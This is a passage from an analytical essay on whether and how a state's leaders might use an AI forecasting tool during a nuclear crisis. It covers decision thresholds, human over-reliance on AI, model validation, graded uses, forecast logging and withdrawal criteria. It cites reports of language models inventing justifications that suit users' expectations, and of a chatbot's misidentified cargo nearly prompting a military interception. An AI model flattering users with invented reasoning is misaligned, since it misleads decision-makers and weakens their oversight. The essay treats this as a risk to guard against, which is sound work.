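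On the whole, keeping the numbers seems better, as long as they are reported with their uncertainty. An official who hears "1%, with estimates from 0.02% to 20%" will almost certainly see that the staff disagree, which "probably limited" would hide.

Carnegie advises forecasters to give one significant figure or only an order of magnitude, to state the uncertainty prominently, and to quantify it where they can. It advises leaders to demand uncertainty estimates from their intelligence agencies, and suggests the range of individual estimates as the simplest kind. Leaders who make their own estimates can ask, "if my estimate is wrong, what are the most likely reasons why?"

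It also recommends that leaders ask each adviser which path to nuclear war seems most likely, preferably separately so that their answers don't converge. If one adviser fears a deliberate strike and another an accident, A could need two precautions even though both advisers estimated 5%.

None of this is likely to be easy, according to the study. Few leaders are comfortable with probabilities, none will spend hours on a probability tree during a crisis, and advisers may hide uncertainty to make the choice simpler.

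### Where the decision turns

A leader doesn't always need a precise estimate. Suppose A can postpone the strike for two days and move its ships out of range, and assume for now that this precaution removes the danger completely. If the loss from taking the precaution is 1 and the loss from nuclear use is 1,000, the precaution is worth taking only when the chance of nuclear use is above 0.1%. At 0.1%, the expected loss from nuclear use is 0.001 × 1,000, or 1, which equals the loss from the precaution.

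| Estimated chance of nuclear use | Expected loss without the precaution | Take the precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 | Yes |
| 0.01% to 0.05% | 0.1 to 0.5 | No |
| 0.01% to 10% | 0.1 to 100 | The range doesn't settle it |

A's leader should ask whether the range includes the point where the decision changes. A range of 1% to 10% is wide, but it lies entirely on one side of that point, so refining the estimate would waste time. The decision remains open if the range is 0.01% to 10%. The ten analysts' estimates differed by a factor of 1,000, but only one was below 0.1%.

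When the range does cross that point, the leader has to judge how likely each end is to be right. Suppose the true chance is either 0.01% or 10%. The average, weighted by how likely each figure is, exceeds 0.1% once the higher figure has about a 0.9% chance of being right. A leader who wants to minimise expected loss should then take the precaution unless they are more than 99% sure of the lower figure.

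This argument is strong but easy to abuse. Anyone can claim a 10% risk, so the most frightened adviser could end up deciding almost everything. The leader can reasonably ask that adviser to describe how nuclear use would come about, and should look just as hard for the dangers of waiting. Waiting two days might convince B that A is weak, or give B time to disperse more launchers. If so, the precaution could also lead to nuclear use, and the leader has to compare two uncertain risks.

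The decision point also depends on the assumption that the precaution works completely. If it removes only a tenth of the danger, the decision point rises tenfold to 1%, and the low end of the 1% to 10% range is no longer above it. If moving the ships alarms B and raises the danger, no estimate of nuclear use, however high, justifies moving them. So the staff need to estimate how much each option changes the risk, which Carnegie says forecasting can't yet do reliably.

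The ratio of 1,000 is a value judgment that no tool can supply. As the National Academies point out, risk information alone can't determine a decision, because decisions also depend on preferences and attitudes to risk. A leader who considers nuclear use only 100 times as bad as the precaution would take the precaution once the probability reached 1%, rather than 0.1%.

People may also be poor at setting this ratio. *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes an experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about a winnable ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city could end sooner, with no more American troops killed. The strike was supported by 31.6% of those told it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6% of those told it would kill 2 million.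 Slovic and Lin attribute the small difference to *psychic numbing*, the failure of feelings to keep pace with the number of victims.

If every death counts equally, a strike that kills 2 million people is 20 times as bad as one that kills 100,000. A decision point of 0.1% for the smaller strike would then fall to 0.005% for the larger one. Someone who feels much the same about both strikes will use similar decision points for them, and one of those could be wrong by a factor of about 20 even if the forecast is perfect.

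The participants then saw both strikes side by side. Support for the one that would kill 2 million fell to 5.1%, while support for using one or the other rose to 40%. The fall is unsurprising, because few people would choose to kill 20 times as many civilians for the same benefit. The rise is more worrying for A's staff, because adding the deadlier strike seems to have made the other one more acceptable. If the tool lists "bomb the airfield" beside "bomb the airfield and the launchers", the first may look like the moderate choice. The staff should also show the leader each option separately, alongside the option of not striking.

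### Deferring to the machine

Slovic and Lin argue that AI could contribute to a nuclear war even if it launches nothing, recommends no strike and makes no error. They imagine an exercise in which an AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move, and a worried official sees the movement as possible preparation. A's leader is in much the same position. Warnings, images and reports can now arrive faster than anyone can digest them. Slovic and Lin argue that better accuracy alone won't ensure that leaders give suffering its proper weight. They want institutions to protect leaders from their worst impulses, even when AI adds to the pressure to act.

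The survey supports the claim about human judgment, since its participants had explicit casualty figures and still responded weakly to them. But it didn't involve AI, so it can't show that machines make the problem worse. Other experiments are more useful for testing that.

In a 2024 study, Colin Holbrook and colleagues briefly showed people images and asked them to tell enemy fighters from civilians and decide whether to fire. A robot then gave its opinion, disagreeing at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft, with advice from either a human or an AI. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to rely on it too much, while those with the least experience were slightly averse to it. A president who has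 had a few good briefings on AI may therefore be more likely to rely on it too much than one who has had none.

Both experiments tested quick judgments about pictures. A leader forecasting what B will do has more to discuss, and has advisers to discuss it with. But time pressure reduces that advantage, and a forecast is much harder to check than a judgment about a picture.

A recent incident shows how this can go wrong outside the laboratory. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes a report, circulated in the American military during the war with Iran, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Israel National News, which gives further details of CNN's account in *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* (2026),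 an analyst had asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about the ship's manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. American forces moved to intercept the ship, and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the intelligence more closely and found the error.

The account rests on anonymous sources, and the error concerned a cargo rather than a forecast, but the way the analyst presented the findings is relevant here. The analyst used AI a second time, to turn them into a standard intelligence report. Officers who were used to trusting that format had no obvious sign that the report was based on a chatbot's guess. A decimal point in a forecast similarly makes a guess look like the result of careful calculation.

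In *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, Calabria (2026) expects the problem to grow as AI improves. A system that makes fewer routine errors will earn more trust, and the errors that remain will be more convincing. Overconfident leaders might then overestimate how much of an enemy's nuclear forces a first strike could destroy. This is a prediction, but it fits the overconfidence of the wargame teams that had a cyber weapon.

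A's staff can reduce deference to the tool by having the leader and each adviser write down an estimate before seeing the tool's. Someone who has already written 20% has to explain the difference if the tool's estimate is 2%. Had they seen the 2% first, they might never have thought of 20%. The staff should also state on the first page which parts of the report an AI produced.

The staff can test the format in an exercise. Half of the officers would read that the conflict is "73.7% likely to stay limited", and the other half that the chance is "somewhere between 45% and 90%, and our models disagree". The briefings would otherwise be identical, and both groups would have 20 minutes to decide whether to order the strike. If many more officers in the first group order it, the staff will know that the format is affecting the decision.

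## Decide which uses the evidence supports

A's staff have to decide what they may use the tool for, because even a well-worded estimate can come from a tool that shouldn't be used for that purpose. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, by McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023), includes decision support among the applications that could raise or lower nuclear risk, depending on how a state uses AI and to what end. A single verdict on the tool would not separate the uses that raise risk from those that lower it.

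### How the Pentagon approves a model

*DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), a department-wide instruction from the Department of Defense, requires three steps. *Verification* checks that a model matches its developer's description and specifications. *Validation* compares the model with the real world, always for a specific intended use. *Accreditation* officially certifies that the model is acceptable for that use.

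Suppose the designers of A's simulator give B's president a 30% chance of misreading an air strike. Verification means checking that the program uses 30% and not 3%. Validation means checking whether 30% is close to the truth. For accreditation, a named official considers what the validators found and decides whether the simulator is good enough for a particular use, such as training officers.

The instruction requires a description of the intended use, including the class of problem, how staff will apply the model and what kind of output it gives. The record must also identify the version, the data, the limitations and whoever made the decision. The instruction sets no general minimum for accuracy, because each use has its own criteria. An "accredited" model may therefore have passed a strict test or a lenient one, and readers need to see the criteria to know which.

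Analysts should approve a model for a particular use because it can be right about one thing and wrong about another. *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (2014) gives the example of Newtonian mechanics, which is strictly false but predicts well wherever its errors don't matter. The paper also explains that a good match with data may not be enough, because analysts can measure a model's errors on quantities they observe but generally can't convert those into its error on a quantity they have never observed. Likewise, they can score a model's predictions of mobilisations as a proxy, but they generally can't convert those scores into its error on nuclear use.

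The instruction gives the Defense Intelligence Agency the final say on how models represent foreign forces and capabilities, but doesn't mention foreign leaders' intentions. If the agency validated a model of an adversary's president, it might compare the model with its own reports, and that check wouldn't detect errors in the reports.

### Four conditions for a testable model

Hodges and Dewar's 1992 RAND report, *Is it you or your model talking?*, gives four conditions for validating a model's predictions. *The Case for Repeatable Analysis with Energy Economy Optimization Models* (2020) lists them and finds that long-range energy models fail the first three. The table applies the four conditions to three predictions that A's staff might want.

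| Condition | Where a missile will land | Whether B mobilises this month | Whether B uses a nuclear weapon if A strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts can observe and measure the situation | Yes | Yes | Only if A strikes |
| Its structure is constant over time | Yes | Roughly, for some years | Doubtful |
| Its structure is constant when conditions outside the model vary | Mostly | Partly | Doubtful |
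| Ample data exist for predictive tests | Yes, from test launches | Some, from other crises | No |

Predictions of nuclear use best meet the first condition, because a nuclear explosion is easy to detect. Predictions of intent meet it less well, because B's reasons may stay secret for decades.

The second condition is a problem because B's government can change and because B, unlike a missile in flight, can react to the tool's predictions. If B learns that A's tool treats launcher movements as a bluff, it can move launchers more often to hide real preparations.

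The third condition concerns what the model leaves out. A trajectory model can ignore who ordered the launch, because that doesn't change where the missile lands. But a model of B that ignores a rumoured coup may be missing the main reason B's president would fire. On the fourth condition, no crisis between nuclear-armed states has ended in nuclear use, and simulated crises can't substitute for a real case.

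The second and third conditions may be too strict for a modern forecasting tool. Hodges and Dewar were writing about models with a fixed structure, whereas a good forecaster changes its reasoning when the world changes. AI forecasters have scored well on elections, markets and wars, none of which has a constant structure. Instead, the forecaster's skill has to stay constant from one kind of question to the next. But evaluators would need outcomes to show that this skill extends to nuclear use, so a prediction of nuclear use still fails the fourth condition.

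Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that nobody can validate a numerical model of a natural system, because such systems are open to influences the model omits. They object to the word "validated" itself and criticise people who use it to imply that a model accurately represents physical reality. The Pentagon asks a narrower question, which is how accurate a model is for a given use. Forecasters can answer that for a weather model with a few years of daily forecasts.

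### How rarely anyone has validated military models

In the RAND paper *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model* (1991), the statistician James Hodges described the central models of combat as "arguably almost entirely unvalidated" and expected that most never could be validated. The situation seems to have changed little, and commanders still receive models that have not been adequately validated. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 literature review which found that few tactical or operational models, apart from those based on physics, have ever had adequate validation.

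Aros and McDonald (2023), in *Squashing Bugs and Improving Design*, say that scarce real-world data rules out most traditional methods of validating complex simulations of human behaviour. They recommend data farming, or running a simulation under many combinations of settings and studying the results. This works well for finding bugs and implausible behaviour, but because the results come from the simulation itself, they can't show whether its predictions are accurate.

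Some combat models have been tested against historical battles. In 1996 The Dupuy Institute, an American group that studies historical combat, tested one against 76 battalion-level engagements from the First World War to the period after the Second. The institute offers the test as an answer to American modellers who doubt that such work is useful. Battles leave records of casualties and ground gained, so each engagement provided a different result to compare with the model. A database of nuclear crises would contain the same result, no nuclear use, for every crisis.

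### What a bad model is good for

Hodges calls a model "bad" if data contradict it, if part of it is grossly implausible, or if it is conjecture that nobody has been able to test. A model of nuclear escalation meets at least the last criterion. Hodges lists six legitimate uses for bad models, but not all of them would help A.

One use of A's tool is bookkeeping. It could show where each of B's launchers was last seen, and the staff could check the display against the original reports. Hodges describes a colleague who found models of nuclear exchanges useful for organising data and wanted to count their outputs as bookkeeping too. Hodges objected that turning the inputs into outputs requires assumptions about nuclear combat, most of which have no empirical support.

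Another use is to run an automatic system that people judge only by its results. The US Air Force scheduled repairs with a model that assumed parts fail more predictably than they do. This didn't matter as long as the schedules worked. Nobody can judge a system for managing nuclear crises this way, because too few crises would test it and a failure could be catastrophic.

A model can also support an *a fortiori* argument, in which a conclusion that holds in a favourable case holds even more strongly in a worse one. An Army analyst at RAND used a combat simulation in which every weapon worked as advertised. If an exotic weapon did badly even there, it would do worse in a real battle, so the argument could justify rejecting a weapon but not buying one.

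A's staff might try the same argument with a simulator in which B's president is calm, well informed and fully in control. If bombing the airfield often leads to nuclear use even in that simulation, the real danger should be greater. But the argument works only if every difference between the real B and the simulated one makes nuclear use more likely, and some might not. If B's president has less control over its forces, colonels might fire without orders, but officers might also refuse orders to fire. The staff would need evidence about B to know which effect is larger.

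Hodges also allows the use of models for training, for illustrating an idea to help sell it, and as aids to thinking. He warns that a bad model used as an aid to thinking gives insight only into its own assumptions. Its surprises usually come from an error in the data or code, or are an artefact of one assumption. A surprise is useful if it prompts someone to learn about the real world.

### Four uses, graded

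Most of what A's leader might ask of the tool comes under four uses, which need increasingly strong evidence.

| Use | Evidence needed | Is it available for nuclear escalation? |
|---|---|---|
| List possibilities an analyst missed | Trials in which the tool adds relevant possibilities | The staff can collect it now |
| Challenge an assumption | Reasons the staff can check, and trials with planted errors | The staff can collect it now |
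| Rank options by risk | Good rankings in resolved cases, and a ranking that survives changed assumptions | Partly |
| Give a probability on which a leader acts | Calibration on comparable events | No |

The tool needs no record of accurate forecasts to be used for listing possibilities. If its list includes B seizing a lighthouse in the strait, an officer can decide in a minute whether the idea deserves attention. To test whether the lists help, the staff could take 20 crises that began after the model's training ended and have the analysts and the tool each list ten moves the adversary might make next. Suppose the analysts' list includes the actual move in 14 cases, and the tool's list includes it in three of the other six. The tool would then have found three moves that the analysts missed. Both lists need a fixed length, because a list of 500 moves would include almost anything. The analysts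 should also write their list before they see the tool's.

The staff can judge a tool's challenge to an assumption by its evidence, whatever the tool's record. If the tool cites an intercepted order as evidence that B moved its launchers out of fear, the staff can read the order. The American research programme REASON aims to help intelligence analysts in this way, by evaluating and challenging their conclusions. Probasco and colleagues warn that language models invent justifications that suit the user's expectations, and that such explanations make people more willing to accept wrong recommendations. A tool with this fault would tend to defend the staff's assumptions.

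The staff can test whether the tool challenges false assumptions by planting errors in briefings. Suppose it challenges 80% of the false assumptions and 20% of the true ones. If 5% of the assumptions in a real briefing are false, only about one in six challenges will be correct. That rate is acceptable if checking a challenge takes ten minutes, but a challenge alone would not justify dropping an assumption.

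Ranking options requires better evidence, though not as good as estimating a probability does, because errors that affect all the options equally don't change their order. Suppose the tool puts the risk of nuclear use at 5% if A strikes and 1% if A offers terms. If both figures are five times too high, striking is still the riskier option. But if the tool doesn't account for the fact that an offer would convince B that A is weak, the true risk of offering terms might be 10%, which would make striking the less risky option.

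Past crises can provide some evidence about how well the tool ranks options by their risk of escalation short of nuclear use. The staff could check whether conflicts spread more often after governments chose options the tool rates as risky. Even a good result would be incomplete, because governments avoid options that look dangerous, so the record contains fewer of them. For nuclear use, the staff can only check whether the ranking stays the same when they change the assumptions. That justifies using the ranking to decide which options to examine more closely, but not to choose between them.

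A could reasonably accredit the tool's probabilities for a mobilisation if they had a good record, but it could not accredit those for nuclear use. The leader may still see the tool's 5% within a range of estimates, with a note that no record supports it, but shouldn't order or cancel a strike because of that figure alone. The same applies to an adviser's 5%, which has no better record.

Probasco and colleagues recommend extra scrutiny for any prediction that doesn't rest on both well-understood physical laws and directly applicable data. They also suggest replacing "there is a 90% chance of an uprising" with a statement that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same indicators. This wording is better when there are many past cases. In the strait, the statement would be "none of 20 similar crises led to nuclear use", which sounds more reassuring than a 5% forecast and hides the choice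 of which crises count as similar.

### When exploration becomes prediction

Some people who build simulations would avoid using them for prediction, which is the hardest use. The RUSI essay describes hundreds of simulated runs of a war over Taiwan and of a wider conflict that includes Russia. It calls forecasting who will use nuclear weapons "the wrong benchmark" and says the simulations are valuable for mapping the paths that a conflict might take. This is a sensible response to the shortage of outcomes to test predictions against, because a map of possible paths can reveal a dangerous one even if nobody knows how likely it is.

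But the essay also reports that escalation "often remains bounded", that simulated nuclear strikes are usually limited, and that the most common outcomes are stalemates, pauses or coercive bargaining. A leader deciding whether to bomb an airfield could easily take these frequencies as reassurance that B will keep its response limited.

Hodges saw this problem in 1991. He accepted that a bad model is harmless in purely intellectual exploration, but every policy model he had seen was built with some intention of influencing decisions. Someone also has to choose which paths to show and in what order. Leaving out the paths' frequencies doesn't solve the problem, because a list of ten paths without them makes the far-fetched ones look as likely as the rest.

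*Assessing the Validity of Uncertain Models* (Bigelow and Davis, 2003) proposes qualified labels such as "valid for exploratory analysis". The label is accurate, but the word "exploratory" may be dropped before the analysis reaches the leader, as the condition in the Kherson estimate was.

A's staff can measure whether an exploration is working as a forecast by asking officers for the chance of nuclear use before and after they read it. If the average falls from 10% to 4%, the document has changed the officers' forecast, whatever its title, and it needs the same evidence as a forecast. Some change may be justified, for instance if the document contains new facts about B's forces. The staff could give a second group only those facts and compare how much each group's average changes.

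### What the record should contain

Before approving any use that depends on accuracy, an evaluator should ask for a log of the tool's forecasts, each locked before the outcome was known. For each forecast, the log should include the exact question, the evidence the tool received, the model version and every answer from repeated runs. It should also include questions the staff later dropped, because they could otherwise remove the ones the tool answered badly.

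Recorded failures should include invented sources, contradictions found in consistency tests, and errors an officer caught just in time, as well as bad scores. Probasco and colleagues recommend that each military unit have an AI safety officer to record such incidents, much as safety officers report other mishaps. A unit may report nothing for a year because its tool is excellent or because its commander dislikes bad news, so inspectors should read some of the raw logs themselves.

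The record should also show how human analysts did on the same questions, with the same evidence and deadline, alone and with the tool. Suppose the analysts score 0.15 alone, the tool scores 0.12 and the analysts using the tool score 0.14. The tool is more accurate than the analysts, but they lose most of its advantage when they use it, perhaps by overruling it when it is right. Approval should depend on the score of whichever arrangement A will use in a crisis.

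All of these scores apply to one version of the model. In *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026), which tests the consistency of language models' economic judgments, the two newest models were available only under undated names. A later run under the same name may reach a different model, and the two results in some of the paper's comparisons may come from different models. The Pentagon's instruction requires the record to identify the version, which is impossible if the supplier changes the model without saying so. A's staff therefore need a fixed copy of the model or a contract that guarantees one.

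Retesting an updated model takes time because the world has only about five international crises a year. A supplier that updates its model every three months will replace each version after roughly one crisis, so most of the tool's crisis record would belong to models that A no longer uses. The new version can answer the old questions again, but it may have learned the outcomes in training. The staff could test each update on hundreds of ordinary questions that resolve within weeks, keep the old version in service until the results arrive, and accept fewer updates. They would have to decide whether keeping a longer record for each version is worth the delay in getting a better model.

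### When to withdraw the tool

Probasco and colleagues say that commanders should be able to reverse a tool's deployment and should set criteria for continuing it. They compare this with rules of engagement, which commanders already tighten or loosen as circumstances change. The staff should write the criteria before they start to depend on the tool.

The staff might use resolved forecasts as one criterion, suspending the tool if five or more of 20 events that it gave a 10% chance happen. If the events are independent, a well-calibrated tool would fail this test about 4% of the time, and a tool whose 10% events happen 30% of the time would fail it about 76% of the time. With four such tests a year, a well-calibrated tool has about a 16% chance of failing at least once. A failure should therefore lead to a suspension and a review, not automatic removal.

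Other reasons to suspend the tool don't depend on scores: B may have tampered with the tool's data, the supplier may have changed the model without notice, or staff may have started using it for something nobody approved. Probasco and colleagues cite reports that Israel's military used the targeting systems Lavender and Gospel as decision aids under extensive oversight until October 2023, then relied on them with much less checking. There is a similar risk in the strait, because a tool that A approved for listing possibilities will also give the leader a number if asked.

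A also has to be able to withdraw the tool in practice. McDonnell and colleagues list the loss of human skills among the risks of using AI in nuclear operations. If A's analysts have let the tool write every first assessment for three years, they may be worse at the job than before they had it. Regular exercises without the tool would keep them in practice and show the staff what they would lose by switching it off.

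### What secrecy prevents

The Pentagon's instruction says that validation plans and results should be accessible within the department, to other agencies and to people outside government, "as applicable". A government would probably keep most of the plans and results for a tool that predicts nuclear escalation secret, for good reasons. B could use a list of the tool's errors to deceive it, and the forecasts would reveal what A expects B to do.

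When a tool's test record is secret, outsiders can't tell whether the tool is well tested or its owners merely say it is. They don't know which questions the staff asked or dropped, or how well the analysts did. The people who can check are often those who built the tool, paid for it or supplied its intelligence. The record may be excellent, but while it stays secret it gives outsiders no additional reason to trust the tool.

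A could allow some checking without publishing everything. It could give a security-cleared team access to the full log and let the team report to the legislature as well as the military. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of each locked forecast, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Adding random text to the file before making the fingerprint would prevent B from working out the forecast by guessing. When A released the file years later, historians could confirm that nobody had rewritten it. But they couldn't be sure A had released all its forecasts unless A had published the fingerprints in a numbered series with no gaps.

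Probasco and colleagues want militaries to publish at least some incident reports, partly so that others can avoid the same mistakes. They also think regular reporting could help rivals communicate when an AI system fails in a way that looks aggressive. If A had admitted such failures before, B would have more reason to believe that A moved its missiles because its tool caused a false alarm.
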